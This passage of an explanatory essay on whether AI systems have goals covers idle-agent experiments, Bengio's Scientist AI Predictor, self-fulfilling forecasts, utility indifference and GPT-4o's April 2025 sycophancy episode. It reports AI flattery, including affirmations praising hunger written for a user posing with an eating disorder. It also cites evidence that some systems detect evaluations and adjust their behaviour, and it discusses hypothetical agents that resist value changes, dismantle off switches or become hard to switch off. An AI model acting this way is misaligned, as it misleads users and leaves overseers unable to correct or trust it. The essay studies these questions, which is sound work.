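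Some of the agents later became very productive. One composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and another collected its essays into a book and sold a copy to a stranger for $5. But they still had some outside direction. Each had to stay within a budget, and the team treated running out of money as death. A separate process also used a language model to judge the results of the agent's actions, and revised a file of policies when the same lesson recurred. This is selection by a criterion inside the system, as the first three steps require, but the researchers built it in.

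Between early April and mid-May, the agents' self-directed writing became easier to tell apart, even though two pairs of agents ran on the same model. Their accumulated memories had probably begun to give them some direction of their own.

### Preferences, probable text or leftovers of training

There are at least three ways to explain these habits. They may be preferences, in which case GPT-5 makes things because it prefers having made something to having made nothing. They may be the text that the prompt makes most probable, since the human writing a model is trained on includes many stories in which an AI with free time wonders what it is. Or they may be left over from training to be helpful, in which case a model that has learned to produce useful things for users continues to do so when there is no user.

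| Change to the experiment | Preferences | Text the prompt makes probable | Leftovers of training to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt | The agent pursues the same kind of outcome | The habit changes with the associations of the words | The habit lasts, and is strongest when the wording suggests a user |
| Take away a tool | The agent finds another way to the same outcome | The agent does whatever the remaining tools suggest | The agent still makes or offers something a user might want |
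| Make the habit defeat its apparent purpose | The agent changes what it does | The habit continues, unless the new results make different text probable | The habit continues, unless the agent has learned to care whether it helps |

The readings overlap. Training changes which text is probable, and at a temperature near zero, whatever an agent writes is close to the most probable continuation. In that sense the second reading is always true and explains as little as the function U does for the twitching robot. The second reading can be tested only if it means that the habit comes from associations of the particular words in the prompt. A leftover of training may also be a preference, just as natural selection gave the plankton an objective. A preference differs from a mere habit in how the agent responds when its choices lead to different outcomes.

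**Prompts.** Researchers have changed the prompt more often than anything else, with mixed results. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a system prompt forbade GPT-5.2 to design frameworks, number its versions, write code or produce structured documents. Two copies began with an ordinary conversation about being busy but unsatisfied. By turn 22 they had a decision procedure, and they finished with rules for writing a paragraph. Since the habit returned even though the prompt forbade it, the prompt's wording probably didn't cause it. But when the prompt also set climbing as the topic, the copies talked about climbing throughout all three runs, though in a very technical way.

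When Kozachek and Srivastava reworded their open-ended prompts, Llama 3.1 8B still wrote boilerplate, and the few files that Qwen2.5 7B wrote mostly agreed with the records. How often each model acted varied more. Llama's rate of production ranged from 30% to 100%, and in one folder Qwen asked for an instruction in 60%, 0% or 100% of runs, depending on the wording. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) also found that an agent that set its own tasks was sensitive to the design of its prompt. In Ou's experiment, a suggestion to spend 80% of the time improving existing work and 20% exploring led Claude to stop adding shallow features and develop the mathematics of its simulation. In these cases the model seems to determine what kind of thing the agent does, while the prompt strongly influences how much it does and how.

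**Tools and surroundings.** None of these studies removed the tool that an agent's habit relied on to see whether the agent would find another way. The o3 agent that couldn't run its code did check it by hand instead, but that was one run without a comparison. Surroundings were better tested, because Kozachek and Srivastava compared their office folders with 1,000 runs of the same models in a nearly empty folder. The share of open-ended runs that produced something was about the same (16.0% in the nearly empty folder), and the models ranked in a similar order (correlation 0.79). However, agents wrote that they needed an instruction in 32.4% of runs in the offices and only 1.2% in the nearly empty folder. This suggests that a workplace makes the models act more like assistants, as both the probable-text and the leftover readings would predict.

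**Training.** The developers of OLMo, a family of open models, publish versions saved at different stages of training, so researchers can give each version the same openings. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of a version from late in the first stage, when the model learns to imitate good answers, always ended up repeating the same thanks and offers of help word for word. After the next stage, which trains the model on people's or other models' preferences between answers, the copies wrote programming tutorials and fantasy fiction. Late in reinforcement learning, most conversations shrank to lines such as "I listen. I wait." The openings were the same each time, so training must have caused the differences.

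The same research suggests instead that long conversations take a model so far from its usual situation that it reverts to behavior it learned before assistant training. That might explain why the copies repeated themselves, but not why they repeated polite offers of help, which assistant training adds. However, the finished OLMo models had no single end state, so training a model to be helpful does not always produce a strong habit.

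**Consequences.** This test matters most for step 4, but nobody has done it properly on agents without a task. The agents in OpenLife changed course when their results were poor. For instance, when mass posting drew little response, they turned to writing that only they could produce. But they had a budget to protect and a process that judged their results, and the researchers kept changing the system, so this does not show which results the models would respond to without those additions.

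Other evidence suggests preferences in a weaker sense, in which a system's choices rank some options above others. According to *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Mythos Preview tended to choose difficult tasks and tasks that gave it more freedom to act. The state a conversation ends up in is much weaker evidence of a preference. One comment on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* compares reaching such a state to eating every crisp in a bowl, when stopping to think would make the person realise they were full. The person is drawn to each next crisp but need not have wanted to empty the bowl.

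Asking the agents would not settle whether they have interests. Szeider (2026), *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, describes a later experiment in which four models tried to submit data to a program that rejected every attempt for a new reason. At each step they rated how unpleasant the task was from 1 to 7, and the ratings rose as the attempts failed. Some agents also had a tool described as clearing their "internal buffers" and restoring equilibrium, but it only returned a reassuring message. After they used it, the ratings fell by 1.17 points on average, while a tool with a neutral description had little effect. Either the ratings did not reflect anything inside the model, or the message changed something inside it, as a placebo might. In both cases the ratings were no guide to how the task was going, so they are poor evidence that an agent has an interest in how its work turns out.

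For now, habits left over from training best explain why agents produce documents nobody requested or wait for instructions when nobody is there to give them. A small bias that grows with repetition best explains the conversations that end in bliss. Neither explanation requires the agent to have an objective, but neither rules one out. A habit that persists after being explicitly forbidden should be tested more carefully than it has been.

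A version of the intervention test would be easy to run on an agent that habitually produces documents. The agent would work in a folder where each new document deletes the previous one, and it would see the list of remaining files after every step. If it wants finished work to exist, it should notice the losses and start adding to a single file. If producing documents is only a habit, it will keep writing new ones.

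## Predictors and other AI designs meant to have no goals

In the experiments with idle agents, researchers gave no task to models that companies had trained to be useful. Other researchers want to leave out goals when they design or train the system. Shah, who introduced the twitching robot, defended this possibility in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019). Even a very intelligent program can choose actions without rating their consequences. One of Shah's suggestions was a collection of AI services that each work on a limited task for, say, an hour. Shah claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule out a system without goals, and did not claim to know how to build one.

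Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, was about equally pessimistic about AI with and without goals. Dai replied that goal-directed agents are economically efficient "for free", while the alternatives have to be both safe and efficient, and competition may turn them into something close to goal-directed agents anyway. Shah answered that a system with some chance of causing a catastrophe is less efficient than it looks, so if everyone involved understood the danger, the alternatives would not need to be as efficient to compete. Dai also pointed out that a theory of goal-directed agents already exists and might one day let people prove things about their safety. Shah agreed that the lack of a comparable theory was the biggest drawback of doing without goals. Of the designs in this section, a system that only makes predictions has the most developed theory.

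### Separating claims from facts

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed this system, Scientist AI, as an alternative to the agents that leading companies are trying to build. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, launched the nonprofit LawZero to develop it (Booth, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*, 2025). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that Scientist AI's central part, the Predictor, is safe. The Predictor takes a question and returns a probability. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, compares it to a weather model that doesn't care what the weather is.

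The Predictor differs from a language model first in its data. Before training, a program labels every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, which records only that someone said something. For example, the false claim that the Earth accelerates upwards at 9.8 m/s² becomes the true statement that the Flat Earth Society made this claim in 2025.

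A second model, the Explainer, proposes facts that might account for each communication act. One of these facts must be that the claim is true. The Predictor therefore has to learn how likely the claim is to be true, as well as how likely people are to make it.

These two probabilities can be very different. Suppose a drug has a 50% chance of working, and there is a 90% chance that its seller will say it works if it does and an 80% chance if it doesn't. The Predictor should then give an 85% chance that the seller will say the drug works. Once the seller has said so, the Predictor should give only a 53% chance (0.45/0.85) that the drug works, because the seller would be almost as likely to say so if it didn't. A model that imitates sellers would usually say that the drug works.

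Training adjusts the Predictor using a score that is zero only when every answer equals the statement's Bayesian posterior probability, which is its probability after taking a fixed dataset into account. Bengio and colleagues also require training to be "consequence-invariant", which means that nothing in it may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have once people use them. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world results, as well as saving several versions of the Predictor and keeping the one that turns out most accurate in use. If LawZero later observes the effects of a prediction, it may record them as ordinary data for a future training run.

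Ordinary program code, which people can inspect, controls what happens to the Predictor's answers. Before releasing an answer, the code queries the Predictor for the probability of harm with and without the release. Suppose that probability is 1% if the system withholds the answer and 5% if it releases it. The odds of harm rise from 1:99 to 1:19, about a fivefold increase, so a guardrail that allows at most a doubling of the odds would block the release.

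### Why training should not produce a goal

Bengio and colleagues accept that training could in principle produce a Predictor that pursues a hidden goal, but they argue that this is very unlikely. The harms they consider require many coordinated errors, such as a long series of safety checks that all wrongly indicate no danger. Few of the possible Predictors would make such errors, and no training signal favours those few. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, likewise argues that agentic predictors are an exponentially small part of the space of predictors.

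The formal result is a bound:

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

When possible Predictors are grouped by training score and weighted by how likely they are as random starting points, R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a group.

For example, suppose a harmful plan succeeds only if forty safety checks all fail, and each check fails independently in half of the Predictors in a group. R is then 1/2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. Even if training multiplies this share by a thousand, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is at most about one in a billion.

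The weakest part of this example is its assumption that the checks fail independently. R may be far larger if a single flaw, such as a tendency to underestimate one kind of harm, can make all forty fail. Bengio and colleagues argue that R and C are small, but they have not measured either. C need not be close to 1, since a network can drift a long way among settings that fit its data equally well. This drift does not depend on how the network's answers affect the world, so it would produce a dangerous Predictor only by coincidence, though such a coincidence is harder to rule out than the small value of R suggests.

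Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, people who misuse a Predictor, or several Predictors that interact. They specify what the labelling of the data must achieve but do not provide a finished method. The design also calls for training a new model from scratch, which Wiblin notes would be expensive at full scale. Bengio and colleagues suggest that adapting an existing language model could still provide evidence about whether the approach makes AI safer and more accurate.

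### Goal agnosticism

A related proposal, goal agnosticism, starts from the idea that an ordinary language model is close to having no goals before assistant training. A system is goal-agnostic if it has no preference about the outside world that holds across all inputs, and if a typical input has only a negligible chance of making it act like a dangerous goal-seeker. Such a model can still play chess to win when given the record of a strong player's game, but it would just as readily continue a recipe if given one.

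This kind of training scores a model on the probability it gave to each next word in an enormous collection of text. One reason to expect no goal to result is that the text is so varied. For example, it may include games of chess and of antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. A general preference for keeping pieces would improve the model's predictions in chess and worsen them in antichess, so training makes the preference depend on which game is being played. With millions of authors and programs in the data, hardly any preference would improve predictions everywhere.

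Training also scores each word separately against text that already exists, so a model gains nothing by favouring words that would make later text easier to predict. Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and the text after "yes" is much easier to predict. If the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct word, giving each word 50% produces an average loss of 0.69, while giving "yes" 90% and "no" 10% produces 1.20. Favouring "yes" doesn't reduce the loss on later words either, because the text continues with "no" half the time whatever the model predicted. If the score instead counted correct predictions over a whole passage that the model wrote itself, always writing "yes" would raise the score. A model scored this way would still be a predictor in the ordinary sense, but it would have an incentive to steer.

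Bengio and colleagues trust ordinary language models less. They think a model trained to imitate people plausibly picks up human drives, such as self-preservation. In their view, later training on people's ratings makes the problem worse by rewarding answers for their effect on the raters.

Part of this disagreement is about what counts as the system. When a language model continues a story in the voice of a schemer, the model may have no constant goal, but anyone dealing with the schemer is dealing with a system that has one. Advocates of goal agnosticism accept this and rely on people to choose inputs that produce safer characters. They also accept that a very capable model of this kind would be extremely dangerous in the wrong hands. A builder therefore learns fairly little about what a deployed system will do from knowing that its underlying model is goal-agnostic. Scientist AI would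 go further if it worked, because it is supposed to answer factual questions without speaking in anyone's voice.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

A predictor with no goal can still affect the world, because people act on predictions. Suppose an influential system forecasts the probability that a bank will fail this month. If the forecast is 50% or less, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If the forecast is higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank has a 99% chance of failing.

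A forecast of 5% is correct once the system has published it, and so is a forecast of 99%. A forecast of 30% is wrong, because it leaves depositors calm and the true probability is then 5%. Bengio and colleagues write the condition for a self-consistent forecast q as

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Here Q is the Predictor's answer, y is the event, x is the background information, and Q̃ is the forecast the system publishes. "Do" means that the system sets this forecast to q and takes the effects into account.

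Honesty doesn't determine which of the two forecasts to publish, but learning from measured accuracy would favor one of them. If an event has probability p and the forecast is also p, the expected squared error is p(1 − p). That is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 for the forecast of 5% and 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 for the forecast of 99%. Publishing the 99% forecast of failure can therefore cut the system's expected error by almost four fifths. The system needs no preference about the bank's fate to do this, because the reduction comes only from making the future easier to predict.

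In Scientist AI, the Predictor predicts what would happen after each possible forecast, and its training uses none of the results as a reward. The surrounding code then picks a forecast by criteria that people have written and checked, such as choosing the safer one. In this case it would publish 5%. That choice ranks a bank that survives above one that fails, so the complete system has a preference even if the Predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues say that a system built around the Predictor may be an agent.

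Sometimes no forecast is self-consistent. Suppose the government rescues the bank if the forecast probability of failure is above 50%. The actual probability is 1% with a rescue and 60% without one. A forecast of 60% is then far too high because it triggers the rescue, and a forecast of 1% is far too low because it doesn't. The code can then search for the forecast with the smallest error. This is 50%, which doesn't trigger the rescue and is 10 points too low.

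One comment on Shah's essay suggests avoiding the problem with an oracle that never considers the effects of its own answers. Such an oracle could not plan to deceive anyone, but it could still cause a bank run by accident, and it could not warn anyone that publishing its answer would cause the run.

### Does the finished Predictor have an objective?

Training changes the Predictor in a directed way, since its answers move towards the posterior probabilities. The score and the data determine that direction, and both are outside the model. Reinforcement learning passes the intervention test, but Scientist AI's training should fail it for outcomes in the world. For example, if depositors became calmer after LawZero had finalised its dataset, the same training run would still produce the same Predictor.

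Testing the finished Predictor is harder, because an honest forecaster can look like an agent. If someone tells the Predictor that depositors no longer panic, it should predict a lower chance of the bank failing after a warning. Changing its behaviour when the consequences change would normally count as passing a test for agency, but here the correct forecast has changed too.

A better test varies the consequences of the forecast while keeping the answer to the question the same. Suppose the question is whether it will rain tomorrow, and the city will cancel a parade if the forecast is above 50%. The forecast cannot affect the rain, so the Predictor should give the same probability whether the cancellation would ruin a festival or save lives. If it adjusts the probability because of those consequences, it has an objective besides accuracy.

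This test can reveal an objective, but passing it doesn't prove that a Predictor has none. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some AI systems can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour, and a Predictor with a hidden objective might do the same. They also accept that a Predictor could have beliefs it cannot express in language, which the Explainer would not reveal. They therefore rely mainly on the argument about training.

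### Hidden incentives to change the data

A small change to training can lead a learner to act on an incentive that was previously harmless. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that could improve their results by changing the data they would later receive. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it didn't exist, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it given enough ability and experience.

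In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero. In any single round, the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other loses all its randomness in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an expected squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the first number adds about 0.25 to its error but removes the other's entirely, for a total of about 1.25. The learner can therefore reduce its total error over time by predicting one number badly.

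In the other test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers the agent's score by half a point in the current round and raises it by a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates breaks even, while one that always defects loses half a point per round. The researchers set the learning algorithm to optimize only the current round's score, so the agent should have learned to defect.

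Ordinary learning algorithms almost always passed both tests, meaning they did not use the opportunity to change the future. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The scoring stayed the same, and each learner still optimized only for the present. But with large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often made the bad guess or cooperated, because learners that happened to do so had better results and the outer loop copied them.

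Krueger and colleagues found the same effect in the second test even when replacement took place after every round, so the effect did not depend on the outer loop measuring rewards further ahead. They suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so cooperation occurs alongside high rewards. A second kind of outer loop, which adjusted the learner to increase its total reward over a set number of rounds, produced cooperation only when that number was greater than one.

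An outer loop isn't always necessary. In three of five runs, a common method called Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, even though its estimates counted only the current reward. Its own past behavior had shaped the data it learned from. When it defected often, most of its defections followed other defections, and each of those lost half a point. Most of its cooperation followed earlier cooperation, which breaks even, so its estimates never clearly favored defecting.

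Krueger and colleagues reduced the effect with context swapping, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that one learner's sacrifice benefits the next. Bad guesses and cooperation fell nearly to the level of ordinary learning, but cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and replacement after every round.

Context swapping did not work well in a simulated news service. Showing users an article raised their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the recommendations tended to leave. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate sooner, but its users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, the audience typically consisted of one type of user. Above 60% accuracy, the outer loop caused more change than ordinary training did at the same accuracy, and below 60% it caused less.

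The simulation was designed to allow such changes, so we can infer little about real news services from the size of the effect. The experiments do show that the objective can lie in an outer loop while each learner inside it optimizes only for immediate results. They also suggest that Scientist AI's fixed dataset is a better safeguard than a rule requiring such short-term optimization, because it prevents the learner's behavior from affecting the data it learns from.

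The fixed dataset protects only one training run. Suppose a company tries two honest Predictors in two similar towns. One publishes a 5% chance that its town's bank will fail, and the other publishes 99%. If the company keeps the Predictor with the smaller average error, it will probably keep the one whose forecast ruined a bank. Bengio and colleagues forbid choosing this way, but developers have to obey the rule. Users and firms can also select AI systems by their results without running anything they would call a training loop.

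### An agent indifferent to changes in its values

Another approach lets an AI have goals but removes any preference about whether people change them. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) illustrates the problem such a preference can cause with an agent that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. The agent thinks cake and death are equally likely to be what it should value, and it expects that if it asks, someone will tell it that cake is moral. Asking would lead to one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it can cause three deaths and value them at half weight, for a total of 1.5, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong calls this motivated value selection because the agent's present values influence which values it will have later.

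His solution is to compensate the agent for each change. Let u be its current utility function and v the new one. When the change takes place, its score becomes

v − E(v | the change happens) + E(u | the change is blocked) + C.

E is the expected value at the time of the change, and C contains any constants from earlier changes. The instruction to change passes through a device that has a tiny chance of blocking it permanently, so that the last expectation has a meaning.

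Suppose a household robot values cups of tea and expects to make 10 today if nobody interferes. At noon its owner can tell it to value folded shirts instead, and it would then expect to fold 30. Without compensation, a robot that counted only cups would try to stop the owner from giving this instruction. One that added up whatever it valued at the time might try to provoke the instruction, because 30 is more than 10. With compensation, the robot's score after the change is the number of shirts folded, minus 30, plus 10. The expected score is 10 either way, so the robot has no reason to prevent the change or cause it.

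The two adjustments are fixed once the change has happened, so the robot still has a reason to work. It scores 13 if it folds 33 shirts and 7 if it folds 27. But it gains nothing in the morning by preparing for the afternoon. If buying a better ironing board would raise the expected number of shirts to 40, the formula would subtract 40 instead of 30.

Armstrong proves that the agent acts purely on its old values before a change and purely on its new ones afterwards. A robot whose values change at noon from tea to shirts would burn every shirt in the house that morning if that got it one more cup of tea. It might also save its milk in the morning, when it could make two cups, because it could make three in the afternoon, and then make none because by then it values only shirts. Armstrong says that indifference requires the agent to sacrifice future values in this way, though he accepts that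 this may be undesirable.

The robot therefore always has an objective, but it has no preference about which objective comes next. If its owner switches its objective from tea to shirts and then to windows, its values change in a direction set by the owner's criterion. Step 3 of the four-step argument fails for this change in values, although step 4 holds for everything the robot does between changes.

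The owner could still lose control. An indifferent agent has no reason to protect the means of changing it, and Armstrong notes that it might dismantle an off switch for raw materials. The robot could also build a second robot that lacks the compensation. To keep control, the owner must therefore protect the mechanism by other means.

### Agents meant to choose their own values

One proposed kind of AI, which its proponent calls a free agent, can change its own values. A free agent has a map of the situations it can reach and a value for each, and it tends to move towards higher values. Its designer sets only the starting values. The agent can also perform mental actions, such as copying information into a workspace or comparing two memories, and it learns from experience how to combine them into reasoning. This reasoning sometimes changes the values. The proponent hopes that such an agent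 could recognize moral mistakes its makers share, as a free agent built 500 years ago might have recognized that witch-hunts were wrong.

Much of the early selection depends on the agent's starting values, because the agent learns the ways of reasoning that help it reach what it already values. A built-in check for consistency can add a second criterion by keeping rules that agree with the agent's beliefs about value and replacing those that don't. For example, a robot might have fixed rules for acting and a separate stored belief that yellow is the most important colour. A monitoring mechanism eventually detects that the robot's choices don't fit the belief and replaces the rule behind them, so the robot starts to choose yellow shoes over red ones.

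This satisfies the first three steps of the argument. But the consistency check doesn't determine which values the robot ends up with, since the same check would have led to red shoes if the robot had believed in red. An observer can predict that the robot's actions and beliefs will come to agree but, as with Ashby's homeostat, can't predict where it will settle. In a full free agent, the beliefs come from its own reasoning, which depends on its starting values, its surroundings and whatever people teach it.

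Armstrong's problem applies directly to this design. An agent that values cake has a reason to avoid arguments against cake, and a free agent has no compensating term to cancel it. Its present values could therefore persist by influencing the reasoning that is supposed to correct them. Whether the agent makes moral progress or merely becomes more consistent may depend on how well it can reason before its values strongly influence what it thinks about.

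People could try a simpler version with language models by asking a model what training score would make its successor more ethical, training the successor with that score, and asking again. Selection would depend partly on the model's judgement and partly on the people who word the question and decide whether to use the answer.

### What a designer can claim

A designer who says an AI has no goals could mean that the finished model has no objective, that it has no objective about its own future, or that the process that produced and uses it involves no objective at all. These claims need different evidence.

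Bengio and colleagues hope to show that the Predictor model has no objective. Tests like the one with the parade could refute this claim, but no number of them could prove it, so the designer also needs an argument about what training is likely to produce. For now, that argument depends on quantities that nobody has measured. The claim also covers only the model. Someone who puts the Predictor inside a program that picks actions has built an agent, and the competition Dai describes gives companies a reason to do so. LawZero's plan partly allows for this, since *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build.

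Armstrong's formula leaves an agent with no objective about changes to itself that the designer has planned for, and the proof allows the agent to have other goals. Curious game-playing agents learned to avoid dying although nobody had rewarded survival, so the claim that a system has no objective about its own future needs separate support. A designer could test the claim by varying what a planned change of values would lead to and checking whether the system tries to hasten or prevent the change.

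The process of building a useful AI almost always involves an objective somewhere. LawZero chooses the dataset and the score because it wants honest answers, and its guardrail ranks outcomes by how harmful they are. The owner in Armstrong's example wants shirts. Even a developer who wants nothing in particular from a model has to decide which version to keep. If that decision depends on how people responded to earlier versions, it can move successive models in a direction that none of them had as a goal.

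## GPT-4o's turn to flattery: change selected from outside

Something like this happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. An update made the model flatter users so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing its release. Goldman (2025) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called the model "too sycophantic and annoying". In AI research, sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear.

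Besides complimenting users, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT wrote affirmations in praise of hunger at the request of a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder.

Step 3 of the four-step argument is that the criterion behind a directed change lies inside the system that changes. GPT-4o clearly changed in a direction, toward flattery, but most of the criterion lay in users' ratings and in OpenAI's decisions about what to train and release.

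### How the update tipped the balance

Training for each update ends with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers using several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, changed the model's memory of its users, and used fresher training data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

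Suppose the reward signals favour a frank answer over a flattering one by 3 points, and three separate changes each move the balance 1.2 points towards flattery. The frank answer still leads by 1.8 points after any one change and by 0.6 after any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.6, and training starts to push the model towards flattery. Engineers who tested the changes one at a time would have seen no reversal.

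It is less clear how much the users' ratings contributed. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, says the company regularly uses such ratings to shape its models, and attributes the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback. The second account, published three days later, says the update added a signal based on the ratings, which probably amplified the shift. Neither account gives figures.

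### The version that users came back to

OpenAI also chose between finished versions. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers made many candidates for the April update and kept a handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving some users a new version and comparing their reactions with other users'. Users preferred the answers from one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

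Some expert testers at OpenAI said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, which summarises the same investigation, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also raised concerns, but OpenAI went with the A/B results instead. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The other tests looked good, so the company released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

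The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' immediate approval. If flattery gets a thumbs-up in training, it will probably get one in the test too.

Choosing the most popular version can also produce a trend by itself. Suppose five candidates vary randomly in how flattering they are, and flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with how often users return. If both follow a bell curve, the candidate with the highest return rate will on average be 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than a typical candidate. If the company builds five new candidates from each winner, with the same spread as before, ten rounds will move the model 5.8 standard deviations towards flattery. The Price equation describes this kind of selection, which works even if nobody measures flattery.

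GPT-4o could have become more flattering without anyone intending it. OpenAI wanted a personality that felt more intuitive and effective, and its published rules for its models discourage sycophancy. A user who pressed thumbs-up was approving of one answer. GPT-4o may have acquired an objective of pleasing people. An experimenter could test this by telling it that a user dislikes praise and seeing whether it stops praising them. But training would have produced that objective, so the objective would not explain why OpenAI trained and released a version that flattered more.

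A defender of step 3 can widen the boundary, as with the homeostat, and treat the model, its users and OpenAI as one system. This system contains the criterion, and it changed course when flattery brought complaints. OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. So the wider system seems to have had an objective that someone examining only GPT-4o would not have found, and that objective was closer to satisfying users than to flattering them.

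OpenAI then changed its criteria. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat personality problems as grounds to block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily when it used feedback.

### Withdrawn, restored and withdrawn again

Users also influenced how long GPT-4o stayed available. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o. Users protested, and within days Altman said that paying customers could keep it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI (2026) says that some of them wanted more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

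Some users were attached to GPT-4o and didn't just prefer its style. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week it went offline. The Free Press Journal reports that users described the chatbot as more than a tool in a third of the posts and as a companion in 22%. People who post during a protest are probably more attached than most users, but it was their attachment that brought the model back.

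OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after restoring it. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. If that is a share of all users, it would be low anyway, because most people don't pay for ChatGPT and so couldn't choose GPT-4o. Business customers could keep the model in their custom chatbots until 3 April. Users protested, but this time OpenAI did not give way. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust", and one user quoted in TechRadar's *'I'm grieving'* described the model as a gateway into the world of AI.

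GPT-4o's behaviour therefore helped keep it in service, but it didn't need to have that as a goal. If the users who complained in August had loved a model for being curt, their complaints could have saved that model too.

Some of what GPT-4o's supporters liked also outlasted it. The Decoder reports that OpenAI thought GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users emotionally, and that in October 2025, under heavy competition, it aimed to raise daily users by 5% by year's end. OpenAI says that the supporters' feedback "directly shaped" the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offer controls for warmth and enthusiasm. This shows that a trait can pass to later models after the company has switched off the model that made it popular. The change was not simply a return to the flattery of April, since a warm model can still be frank.

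### Three forecasts about selection

The flattering version lasted only a few days, and people disagree about what selection would do over many generations of AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will favour selfish systems. *Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* presents a more radical argument by the philosopher Forrest Landry, that if AI could keep itself going without people, selection would favour whatever code keeps it in existence, regardless of the goals it was given. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, takes nearly the opposite view, that developers select AI for usefulness, which gives it no basic drive to survive.

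All three can be compared using the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread more than others.

| | Variation | Inheritance | Differential survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | AI agents differ in their goals, abilities and constraints | New AIs copy, imitate or learn from earlier ones | Competition spreads the most effective AIs, including deceptive ones and ones that are hard to switch off |
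| Landry | A self-sufficient AI keeps taking in and producing new code | Code stays in the hardware or spreads to more of it | Code lasts if its effects maintain or multiply the hardware that runs it |
| Drexler | Developers try different parameters, designs, training methods and data | Developers reuse whatever worked, including other teams' ideas | What is useful or pleasing to people survives |
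| AI today | Present: OpenAI made many candidates for one update | Present: later models took up what users liked about GPT-4o | Present, but mainly through people's choices, not through AI maintaining itself |

Current AI systems meet all three conditions in a broad sense. The dispute is mostly about the last column, because the conditions don't specify which traits survive.

### Wild animals or domestic ones?

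Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an AI's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the AI intends this. If one company's AI must never break the law and another's only has to avoid getting caught, the second AI has more options, so it will usually do better, and rivals will copy it. Similarly, an AI that is easy to remove is more likely to be switched off than one that a firm has built into its daily operations, even if neither has tried to survive.

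Hendrycks also anticipated parts of what happened with GPT-4o. In his 2023 paper, he warns that training on human approval could reward models for telling users what they want to hear, and that an AI could last longer if people came to rely on it for their wellbeing. But users' reliance on GPT-4o only delayed its retirement, which is much less serious than the loss of control he fears.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, but breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. AI is domesticated in the sense that people currently decide which systems to develop, copy and release. They add that a domesticated AI need not be safe, since people also breed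 fighting dogs and armies may want lethal AI. They agree with Hendrycks that AI would be dangerous if it "went feral", copying itself without supervision and competing for money and computing power.

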